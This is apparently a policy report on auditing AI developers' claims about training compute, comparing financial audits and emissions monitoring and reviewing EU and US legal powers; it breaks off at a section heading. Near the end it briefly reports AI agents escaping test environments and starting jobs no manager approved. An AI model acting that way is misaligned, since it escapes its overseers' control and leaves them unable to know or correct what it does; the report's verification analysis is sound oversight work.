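IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023), the Irish regulator's version of the evidence standard, states that evidence is usually more reliable when it comes from an independent source, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy or a spoken answer. It notes exceptions, such as an independent source that doesn't know the facts. A landlord who supplies power to a data centre is independent but may know nothing about the jobs run there.

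Auditors learned to look beyond paperwork partly from a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. In 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on its books did not exist. Most of this was supposed stock in warehouses and money supposedly owed by customers. The company's president and his brothers had forged the orders, invoices and shipping papers. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the documents but had not visited the warehouses or written to the customers, because standard practice did not then require either step. The American accounting profession made both standard in 1939.

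ISA 501 now requires auditors to attend the inventory count if stock is material, unless this is impracticable. AUASB's *Compiled Auditing Standard* (2023), from Australia's standards board, conforms with ISA 501's inventory rules. A verifier can count accelerators in much the same way, but cannot count accelerator-hours that have already passed. The count shows how much capacity the developer had on that day. To learn how the developer used it, the verifier needs records. According to the auditing standard on evidence, some electronic records cannot be recovered after a certain time, so auditors may have to ask a company to keep them or do the test while they still exist. A verifier who wants telemetry would have to ask the developer to keep it before training ends.

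Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and the account documents were false. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the company's cash.

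CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, calls external confirmations "highly persuasive" because they come from outside the client, but this holds only if the auditor knows who wrote them. IAASB's *Proposed ISA 505 (Revised and Redrafted), External Confirmations* warned in 2007 that they "may not always be as reliable as expected". According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, the auditor must control the requests, including what to ask and whom to ask. Requests work best when sent to a named person who knows the facts.

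A verifier of the example claim should therefore independently find the cloud provider's billing department, write to it and receive the reply directly. The request should cover every account held by the developer and its affiliates, and any side agreement that supplies extra capacity. If the developer refuses to let the provider answer, the verifier can treat this as evidence.

Confirmation with third parties is less useful for detecting an understatement. Wirecard claimed money it didn't have, so its auditor knew which banks to ask. A developer that hides compute hours will not name the provider that supplied them, so its auditor may not know whom to ask.

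Analytical procedures can help when no outside party can confirm a figure. The auditor estimates the figure from related data, decides how large a difference to accept, and compares the estimate with the reported figure. Comparing declared hours with metered electricity is one such test. If the verifier accepted a difference of 12%, roughly the average error of the calibrated power model, the example claim would fail when checked against the cluster's own meter but pass when checked against the meter for the whole site.

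### Drawing a sample

Suppose the verifier has a complete log of the 50,000 accelerators' 108 million hours, each labelled as training, inference, research or idle. It cannot check them all, so it sets a limit on the total error it will accept. The sampling standard from Britain's FRC, the Financial Reporting Council, calls this limit the tolerable misstatement. If the limit is 2.5 million hours, the verifier wants 95% confidence and it expects to find no errors, the calculation is:

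sample size = 3.0 ÷ (2.5 million ÷ 108 million) = 3.0 ÷ 2.3% ≈ 130

If 2.3% of the hours are mislabeled, the chance that a random sample of n hours contains no mislabeled hours is about e^(−n × 2.3%). That chance falls to 5% when n × 2.3% equals 3.0, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05.

The verifier would pick 130 combinations of chip and hour at random, find out which job was running, and check its label against the code, checkpoints and telemetry. If the developer had recorded the omitted training as idle time, about three of the 130 sampled hours should come from it, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does. Even one wrong label would be too many, because the verifier could then say with 95% confidence only that the total error was below about 3.9 million hours.

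The sample grows if the limit is stricter or the fleet is larger:

| Accelerators | Limit on total error | Reason for the limit | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.5 million hours | Size of the omission | 130 |
| 50,000 | 1.11 million hours | Distance to the European threshold | About 290 |
| 50,000 | 0.83 million hours | Three quarters of that distance | About 390 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 million hours | Size of the omission | About 2,600 |

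The verifier can also select every 830,000th hour on the list after a random start. This still gives a sample of 130 hours, but it is certain to include any job of more than 830,000 accelerator-hours. A one-week job on 10,000 chips uses 1.68 million, so a developer would have to divide the work into much smaller entries to have any chance of avoiding selection.

All these numbers hold only if the verifier recognises every wrong label it sees. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) uses the term "non-sampling risk" for wrong conclusions that don't result from the choice of sample. If the verifier could spot disguised training only half the time, its chance of catching the omission with 130 hours would fall from 95% to about 78%. Distinguishing training of the released model from training of an abandoned one could be harder still.

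### Starting from the right list

The sample of 130 works because the mislabelled hours are still on the list. If the developer instead gives the verifier a list of only the 5.83 million declared training hours, every hour on it is genuine, and the verifier could check them all and find nothing wrong.

Auditors have the same difficulty with a company that hides its debts. According to the Irish standard, testing the recorded debts is relevant if the auditor suspects an overstatement, but "would not be relevant" to an understatement. The auditor should instead look at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records that match no invoice, then check whether the debts behind them appear in the accounts. A developer just above a compute threshold has a similar motive to understate its compute, so the verifier also has to start with an outside source and check it against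 the developer's list.

| List the verifier samples | Omitted hours on the list | Hours to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 5.83 million declared training hours | None | No sample is large enough |
| Complete log of 108 million hours, with the omitted work labelled idle | 2.5 million (2.3%) | 130 |
| Independent provider's itemised bill for 8.33 million hours | 2.5 million (30%) | 9 |

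A cloud provider's bill helps a verifier find omitted compute hours only if the developer didn't get those hours from another provider. To look for other providers, the verifier could go through the developer's bank statements and ask what each payment to a cloud company or data centre landlord was for.

The verifier also needs to check the complete log, because the developer produced it. The Irish standard requires auditors to obtain evidence that a company's own data are accurate and complete before relying on them. Schedulers such as Slurm number jobs in order, so a verifier can look for gaps left by deleted jobs, although a developer could hide the gaps by renumbering the rest. Both deleting and renumbering would be harder if the verifier watched an engineer export the log from the live system.

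### Reports on providers and opinions on FLOP

Under ISAE 3402, a service company such as a cloud provider hires one auditor to report on its internal controls, and its customers' auditors can all use that report instead of each inspecting the company themselves. A "type 1" report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six to twelve months.

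A type 2 report on metering under ISAE 3402 would help because no major cloud provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring use. But ISAE 3402 is for controls that matter to customers' financial accounts, so it suits records of hours that determine a bill and may leave out usage records under a flat-price contract.

An opinion on the FLOP total could come under ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results. IAASB's *2025 Handbook of International Quality Management, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2025) prints the ISAEs separately from the auditing standards. The ISAEs offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the checker does enough work to state that the figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the checker does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest a material error. A regulator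 that receives a limited-assurance opinion on 8.4e24 FLOP shouldn't assume that the checker searched hard for missing compute hours.

Both levels of assurance require suitable criteria, meaning rules clear enough for two competent people to reach similar answers. The European rules on compute don't fully meet that condition, because "GPU utilisation" can be read in two ways that can put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold. A checker would have to state which reading it used, or its opinion would mean little.

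### How well audits find fraud

Auditors are not especially good at finding fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud cases by an association of fraud examiners, attributes 43% of discoveries to tips, 15% to internal audit and about 2% to external audit. More than half the tips came from employees. The two scandals fit this pattern. McKesson's treasurer grew suspicious of the company's inventory, and journalists, helped by a whistleblower, questioned Wirecard's accounts long before EY refused to sign them.

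The 2% figure is not a detection rate, because the survey covers only frauds that someone discovered. Most of the cases also involved theft by staff, which external auditors don't mainly look for, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Still, the false financial statements lasted a median of two years before anyone discovered them, which is long enough for a developer to release and replace a model.

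The revised ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, is meant to make auditors more sceptical. IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) lists new duties to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit and to avoid designing tests that favour evidence supporting management's account. Auditors must also reconsider their assessment of the fraud risks before finishing the audit. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the website Ciferi, so there are no results from it yet.

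Inspections give another measure of how well auditors work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, re-examines selected audits and reports those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts in these cases may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the largest firms:

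| Firms | Audits with too little evidence, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB picks most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. In a separate programme for brokerage firms, it found faults in 66% of the audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

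The Big Four's improvement is open to dispute. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% had earlier trends continued, and puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Anyone who judged compute auditors by their inspection results would also need to know how strict the inspectors were.

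The kinds of fault found in financial audits are more useful to a compute verifier than the fault rates. At both BDO and Grant Thornton, auditors most often went wrong in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports they relied on. A compute verifier would depend most on these same two tasks, because utilisation is an estimate and the scheduler log is a report from the client.

### What compute reporting lacks

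Besides good procedures, financial audits depend on records that can be checked against each other. Companies use double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two accounts. A $1 million payment for computing lowers the cash balance and raises expenses by the same amount, so a bookkeeper who deletes one entry leaves the books out of balance. If the bookkeeper deletes both, the payment still appears on the bank's statement. The other party to the transaction also keeps a record and usually has an opposite interest in the amount.

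| Feature | Rented accelerators, billed by the hour | Developer's own accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Partly, because a payment matches the hours | No, an hour can move from "training" to "idle" without a second entry |
| Other party with an opposed interest | Yes, if the provider has no stake in the developer | No |
| Settled standards | No, rules on what to count still differ | No |
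| Licensed and liable auditors | No | No |

The accelerator-hour balance is a little like double-entry bookkeeping because its parts must add up to a fixed total, but no outsider has an interest in the idle time being reported accurately.

Financial auditing standards are still being revised after decades of use, and compute auditors have no agreed standards. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed new versions of the standards on evidence and analytical procedures. Its timetable has final versions due at the end of 2027 and new standards on stock counts and confirmations due in early 2028.

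Auditors also risk losing their licences, paying fines or facing lawsuits if they approve false accounts, though this threat is limited. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and imposed about $17.6 million in penalties, half as much as the year before. Companies also usually pay their own auditors, and experiments on environmental auditors suggest that this can make reporting less honest. A register could provide the licence that AI auditors lack, but a regulator would still have to decide who pays them and what they owe for a mistake.

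### Whether the model transfers

Casper and colleagues think that much of financial auditing carries over to training compute. They propose that developers write an itemised report of their compute, justifying each estimate and exemption, which someone else could audit. Regulators could spot problems in such reports, and companies would take more care when preparing them. Casper and colleagues compare estimates of compute with "fair value" in accounting, where companies estimate what an asset is worth if it has no exact price. These estimates can be imprecise as long as the company documents its method.

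They also recommend a separate legal threshold for cost, partly as insurance against error or fraud in the compute figure. For example, a developer that buys queries to another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it knows what it paid, and an auditor can check that payment with ordinary methods. However, payments would not reveal the developer's actual use of accelerators it bought years ago.

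Financial auditing falls short mainly because it depends on trust and courts. A bank that signs a false confirmation can face prosecution, so the auditor can usually assume that most of the outsiders it writes to are honest. Researchers who design checks for treaties, such as Cankaya, cannot assume this, because no ordinary court could punish a government for ordering a cloud company to confirm a false figure. Treaty verifiers therefore need measurements that don't depend on anyone's signed statement.

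This objection is weaker for a company under domestic law. If the company rents accelerators by the hour from an independent provider, an auditor could already test its claim by asking the provider to confirm the hours and checking a sample of entries from the provider's bill. The regulator would have to settle the counting rules and give the auditor access to both companies' records. The objection is much stronger for a developer that trains in its own data centres, where no outside party can confirm the hours. The auditor could count the chips and inspect the developer's log, but it would need an independent measurement of chip use, such as readings from a sealed meter, to check the log against.

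## What emissions monitoring shows about checking self-reported quantities

Greenhouse gas regulators have long dealt with companies that have reason to understate their emissions and keep the only detailed records of them. Since 2005, the European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) has required power stations and factories to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The system's rules use a value of €80 per allowance in cost-benefit assessments. At that price, a plant that left 100,000 tonnes out of its report would save €8 million.

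Most plants don't measure the carbon dioxide in their chimneys. They calculate it from the fuel they burn:

emissions = energy in the fuel × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns completely. A plant that completely burns 1,000 terajoules of natural gas reports 56,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the standard emission factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule.

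The hardware formula for training compute has much the same form, with accelerator-hours in place of fuel and utilisation in place of the emission factor. But chemistry largely fixes the carbon in a given fuel, so a standard factor for natural gas is rarely wrong by more than a few per cent. Utilisation depends on the developer's software and typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so a default value could be wrong by a factor of three.

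### From monitoring plan to penalty

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which covers monitoring and reporting, requires each plant to have a monitoring plan approved by a national authority. The details here come from the version in force at the start of 2025. The plan lists the plant's fuels, meters and formulas, with evidence that the meters are accurate enough and an assessment of where errors could enter. The plant needs new approval for significant changes, such as a new fuel or a less accurate method.

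A developer could submit a similar plan before training, listing its clusters and explaining how it would measure utilisation. The developer would also have to specify in the plan whether "GPU utilisation" includes recomputation, since this is better decided before anyone knows the result.

The accuracy a plant must achieve depends on its size and on how much each fuel contributes to its emissions. The rules set "tiers" for the data:

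| Tier | Permitted uncertainty in the amount of fuel | Where the emission factor comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | A standard value |
| 2 | ±5% | A national or supplier's value, or an estimate from a related property such as density |
| 3 | ±2.5% | Usually laboratory analysis |
| 4 | ±1.5% | No fourth tier |

The uncertainty is a 95% range for the whole year. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year generally have to use the highest tier for their main fuels, unless this is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. To judge the expense, the authority compares the yearly cost with this benefit:

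benefit = reduction in uncertainty × annual emissions from the fuel × €80

For a fuel that accounts for 600,000 tonnes of emissions a year, reducing the uncertainty from 2.5% to 1.5% is worth 1% × 600,000 tonnes × €80 per tonne = €480,000 a year. If a better meter costs less than that, the plant has to install it.

The European Commission also requires a plant to use a supplier's meter or invoices if they are at least as accurate as its own measurements, more reliable and less open to error. Invoices count only if the buyer and seller are independent of each other. A cloud provider's hourly bill could meet the same test, but not if the provider owned the developer.

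If a meter fails, the plant must fill the gap with a "conservative" estimate, one chosen to avoid understating emissions. Suppose the developer in the example claim said it had lost the scheduler log for the ten days of omitted training. Under an equivalent rule, the verifier would assume that all 10,000 accelerators had been training the model, at perhaps 60% utilisation. That would add about 5.2e24 FLOP to the declared 8.4e24 and put the model well over the threshold, so the developer would have a good reason to keep its logs. Plants in the ETS must keep their records for at least ten years.

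An outside verifier checks the report under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018). A national body must have accredited the verifier for that type of plant. The verifier traces figures back to the original readings, compares them with outside data and gives reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels in auditing. A colleague who did not work on the verification then reviews the file.

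The verifier normally visits the site to inspect the meters, interview staff and look for sources of emissions missing from the plan. It can skip the visit at some simple plants, but not in its first year there, after a significant change to the plan, or three years in a row. A compute verifier would have similar reasons to visit a data centre, especially to look for clusters missing from the developer's list.

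An error is material if it exceeds 5% of reported emissions, or 2% at plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. Verifiers can sometimes treat smaller errors as material. For the 5.83 million hours in the example claim, the 2% limit would be about 117,000 hours, and the omission is more than 21 times as large.

The European Commission doesn't count the permitted uncertainty of a meter as a misstatement, but it does count omissions. An operator can't leave out a boiler on the grounds that the total is still within the plant's permitted uncertainty of 7.5%. Guidance on compute claims could make the same distinction by allowing a margin of error for utilisation that a developer can't measure exactly, but not for omitting hours it knows about.

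Plants must submit their verified reports by 31 March. If a report is missing or unverified, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the plant's emissions. A plant that hands over too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and still owes the allowances. The closest equivalent for compute would be to presume that a model is over the threshold until its developer produces a verified figure.

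### What accuracy tiers for compute could look like

The table outlines a similar system for compute. The percentages are invented. The errors in hours and utilisation are assumed to be independent, so the last column combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Tier | Accelerator-hours | Utilisation | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's own summary, ±10% | Default of 60% | ±10%, plus any overstatement from the default |
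| 2 | Complete scheduler log, checked against a chip count, ±5% | Calculated from logged tokens per second, ±10% | ±11% |
| 3 | Independent provider's bill or a log exported in front of the verifier, ±2.5% | Measured by re-running random segments, ±5% | ±5.6% |
| 4 | Signed meters on the chips, ±1.5% | Operations counted by the same meters, ±2% | ±2.5% |

The fourth tier isn't available yet, because on-chip meters still need years of development.

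It would make sense to assign tiers by how close a model is to the threshold rather than by the size of the developer. To be clearly under 1e25 FLOP, an estimate has to be below about 9.0e24 if its uncertainty is 11%, or about 9.5e24 if its uncertainty is 5.6%. A developer whose model used 2e24 FLOP could stay in the first tier, because even the 60% default would leave the model far below the threshold. A developer whose model used 9.2e24 FLOP would need the third tier to show that it was under.

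Better tiers would not expose the example claim, though, because they measure only how accurately a developer has counted the work on its list. The 5.83 million declared hours are real, and the developer could document all of them to the standard of the third tier. The result would be 8.4e24 FLOP with an upper limit of 8.9e24, which would look more convincing than a rough estimate but would still be false.

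### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Plants in the ETS hire their own verifiers, but the rules try to protect the verifiers' independence. For example, a verifier can't help write the monitoring plan it will check, and a lead auditor who has checked the same plant for five years must then stop checking it for three years.

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested a more radical change. Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

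- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). In repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

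The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, presumably because they had more to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

This is unusually strong evidence because the plants that joined the new system were chosen at random. But the experiment tested the changes largely as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a smaller effect.

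The regulator could hire auditors to check compute claims, using a fund that developers pay into. A second team would recheck part of each auditor's work. Suppose an auditor samples 130 accelerator-hours from the 50,000-chip fleet and ignores the mislabelled ones. If the second team rechecked a fifth of the sample (26 hours), it would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one wrong label. An auditor who did this for three such developers would have an 84% chance of being caught.

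The second team would be checking a finished training run, which can't be measured again the way the engineers in Gujarat could measure a working chimney with a new probe. The team would have to use the same stored logs and checkpoints as the first auditor, or re-run some of the training.

A regulator could also look for an unusual number of compute claims just under 1e25 FLOP, like the cluster of emissions readings just below the limit. Few developers train models of that size, so the pattern would take time to appear. It would not prove dishonesty, because a developer can stay below the threshold by training a smaller model.

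### Three cases in which outside evidence contradicted the figures

The US government estimates methane emissions from the oil and gas industry largely by multiplying counts of equipment and activity by standard emission factors. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) instead uses measurements taken at industry sites, checked against readings from aircraft. It estimates that the industry released 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60% more than the government's figure. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly one million aerial measurements of sites in six regions and found emissions of about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory.

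Neither study's findings depend on companies having lied. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the official method misses gas released when equipment malfunctions, and a few large leaks can account for much of the total. Default values for utilisation could cause a similar error. An average taken from ordinary training runs would underestimate the compute used by an exceptionally efficient team, and such teams are probably more likely to train the largest models.

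China's case did involve falsified records. Its national carbon market opened in 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies, which calculate their emissions partly from the carbon content of their coal. A company without proper laboratory tests had to use a default of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, 30% above the standard figure for bituminous coal from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The high default was meant to encourage testing, but it also rewarded companies for inventing tests, because a company with a test result equal to the international figure would report 23% less carbon dioxide from the same coal.

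China's environment ministry sent inspectors to examine the records behind emissions reports, and in March 2022 it publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of misconduct that included tampering with coal samples and falsifying test reports. The ministry also cut the default carbon content it assumed for untested coal to 0.03085 tonnes per gigajoule, which reduced the benefit of falsifying a test.

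The 60% default in the sketch of compute tiers would create an even stronger temptation, because a developer that replaced it with a measurement of 40% would lower its reported compute by a third. Honest developers should be able to replace the default, so the verifier would have to check the measurement at least as carefully as the hours. A signature from an outside laboratory would not be enough, since in China the companies that prepared or tested the data contributed to the problem.

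Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

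A developer could use a similar trick if a verifier measured utilisation during a demonstration arranged in advance. The developer could choose inefficient settings for the demonstration, so that the chips reached 28% utilisation instead of their usual 40%. The verifier would then calculate only 8.4e24 FLOP for the 8.33 million hours. To prevent this, the verifier should measure utilisation from the actual run, using logged tokens per second and segments it chooses afterwards.

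| Case | What was wrong | What exposed it | Closest test for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American methane | Standard factors missed large leaks | Measurements on the ground and from aircraft | An independent meter on the cluster |
| Chinese coal | False laboratory results | Inspection of samples and test records | Comparing a utilisation report with the original logs |
| Volkswagen | Cars behaved differently during tests | Measurements on ordinary roads | Measuring the real run, not a demonstration |

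### Why compute is harder to check

Researchers could detect the missing methane in the air without the companies' records. Floating-point operations leave no such trace. They turn electricity into heat, but a heat or power reading from outside a building covers everything the chips are doing. A well may also still be leaking when an aircraft returns the following year, whereas a training run ends after a few weeks or months, so an outside measurement has to be in place before the run begins.

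Fuel usually comes from another company, which keeps its own record of the sale. ETS plants can use those records to calculate what they burned:

fuel used = deliveries − fuel moved elsewhere + opening stock − closing stock

A developer with its own data centre buys its chips once and can then use them for years without a transaction for each hour of use. It keeps buying electricity, but the utility's bills don't show which model the electricity was used for.

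Confidentiality is also a bigger obstacle for compute than for emissions. National authorities make ETS emissions reports available to the public, although companies can mark information as commercially sensitive. The amount of gas a cement works burned may interest its competitors, but knowing how many parameters a new model has and how many tokens it was trained on could help a rival developer copy its design. A compute verifier would need to see the parameter and token counts without publishing them.

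A small error also has different consequences in the two systems. In the ETS each extra tonne costs about the same, so a percentage is a reasonable limit on error. With compute, the effect of an error depends on how close the true figure is to the threshold. If a developer reports 9.8e24 FLOP, an understatement of 5% can hide that the model has crossed the threshold. If the true figure is 5e25 FLOP, the developer has the same duties even if it reports only half of that. There is also no price per FLOP, so a regulator can't use the ETS formula to decide how much a developer should spend on a better meter.

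The hardest part of emissions monitoring to copy for training compute is the boundary around the whole plant. A plant's operator owes allowances for everything the plant burns, so moving fuel from one production line to another doesn't lower its emissions total. The European AI threshold applies to a single model, so a developer can lower that model's figure by assigning its computing hours to a different model, without changing the site's total.

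The ETS faces a version of this problem when it gives some industries free allowances. The number depends on what each part of a plant produces, so the European Commission requires verifiers to check that the company has divided its emissions and energy correctly between those parts. They can do this by tracing pipes and checking meters and production records. But on a shared cluster, the same chips may train one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. A system like the ETS could give a regulator a reliable total for the cluster's hours, but the verifier would still need job logs and checkpoints to divide them between models.

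## Access, confidentiality and legal powers

Usually only the developer has the job logs and checkpoints that a verifier needs. Among the authorities that apply compute thresholds, the European Commission has the clearest power to demand such records. American states mostly rely on what developers choose to write down, though Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028.

### What the European Commission can ask for

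The AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider", which is different from the compute provider. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act includes the number of FLOP, the training time and the energy used. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request this documentation, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer has complied with the Act. The Commission can therefore obtain the compute figure. It can probably also obtain scheduler logs, invoices and token counts, because it needs them to tell whether a developer should have notified it of a model above the threshold.

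Developers of open models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If the developer in the example claim had published its weights under an open licence, its false figure of 8.4e24 FLOP would also have excused it from preparing documentation that could disprove the figure. The Commission would then have to ask for the training records as additional information.

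If a developer's answers to an information request are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, but only if the model is already classed as posing that risk. If a developer reports that its model is below the compute threshold, the Commission would therefore have to request information first, and could evaluate the model only if the answers were insufficient.

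The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure for these evaluations. The Commission may demand access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including more access than the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The regulation doesn't mention training records. Its list of types of access is open-ended, but a developer could argue that a log from a training cluster is not part of "the model". A request under Article 91 avoids that argument. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 provides for unannounced visits to a data centre.

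Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. They cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, including negligent ones, so a developer that exported only its "completed" jobs could be liable even if it didn't mean to deceive. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. If a false claim has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most €3 million, which may be less than the cost of the duties the developer avoids. At a 95% chance, it is at most €57 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

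The Commission has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to ten years in total. A developer based outside the European Union must have a representative who keeps the technical documentation for ten years, but that duty doesn't cover raw telemetry or scheduler logs. The Commission would need to request those early because they may not be kept long enough.

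It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, unless a model escaped and affected the European market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Under either reading, the Act might not cover a large teacher model that a developer keeps for internal use.

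### The first requests

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions questions about compute.

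On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that her staff had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a developer's honest account of its compute could also be incomplete, because agents can start jobs that no manager approved.

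Several civil society groups asked European leaders that month to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about compute use. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The Commission has the legal power to request a scheduler log, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

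### American federal and state law

The United States briefly required companies to report on training runs above 1e26 operations, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, which a verifier could have used for an accelerator-hour balance. The threshold for clusters was 1e20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips like those in the example claim, so the example developer's 50,000 chips would have been below it. The order gave no routine access to logs.

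California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks, reports on new models and notice of serious incidents, but not a training compute figure. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this may not cover a false FLOP count. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The state's attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

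Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these laws, which depend mostly on documents developers write themselves, with the independent verification Illinois has added. A large developer there must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, and the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. No such standards yet exist for training compute.

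Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions. Scheduler logs could count as necessary if the auditor has to decide which of the company's models the law covers. But only companies that already qualify must hire an auditor, so a developer that hid enough compute to keep all its models below the threshold would never have to let one in. The law is more useful against a company that has one declared frontier model and claims a second is just below the threshold.

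Two California measures from 2026 concern who may check AI companies. SB 813 deals with independent verification bodies, and AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors. A register helps a regulator find a qualified auditor, but the auditor still needs a right to see the company's records.

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a verifier could see a company's compute records under it only if that company agreed.

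| Law or agreement | Compute figure | Underlying logs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request | Probably, as additional information |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on large runs and clusters | No routine access |
| California SB 53 | No routine report | Only through an investigation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No routine report | Only through an investigation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | If the auditor needs it | If the auditor needs them |
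| White House accord | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |

### Cloud firms, utilities and foreign sites

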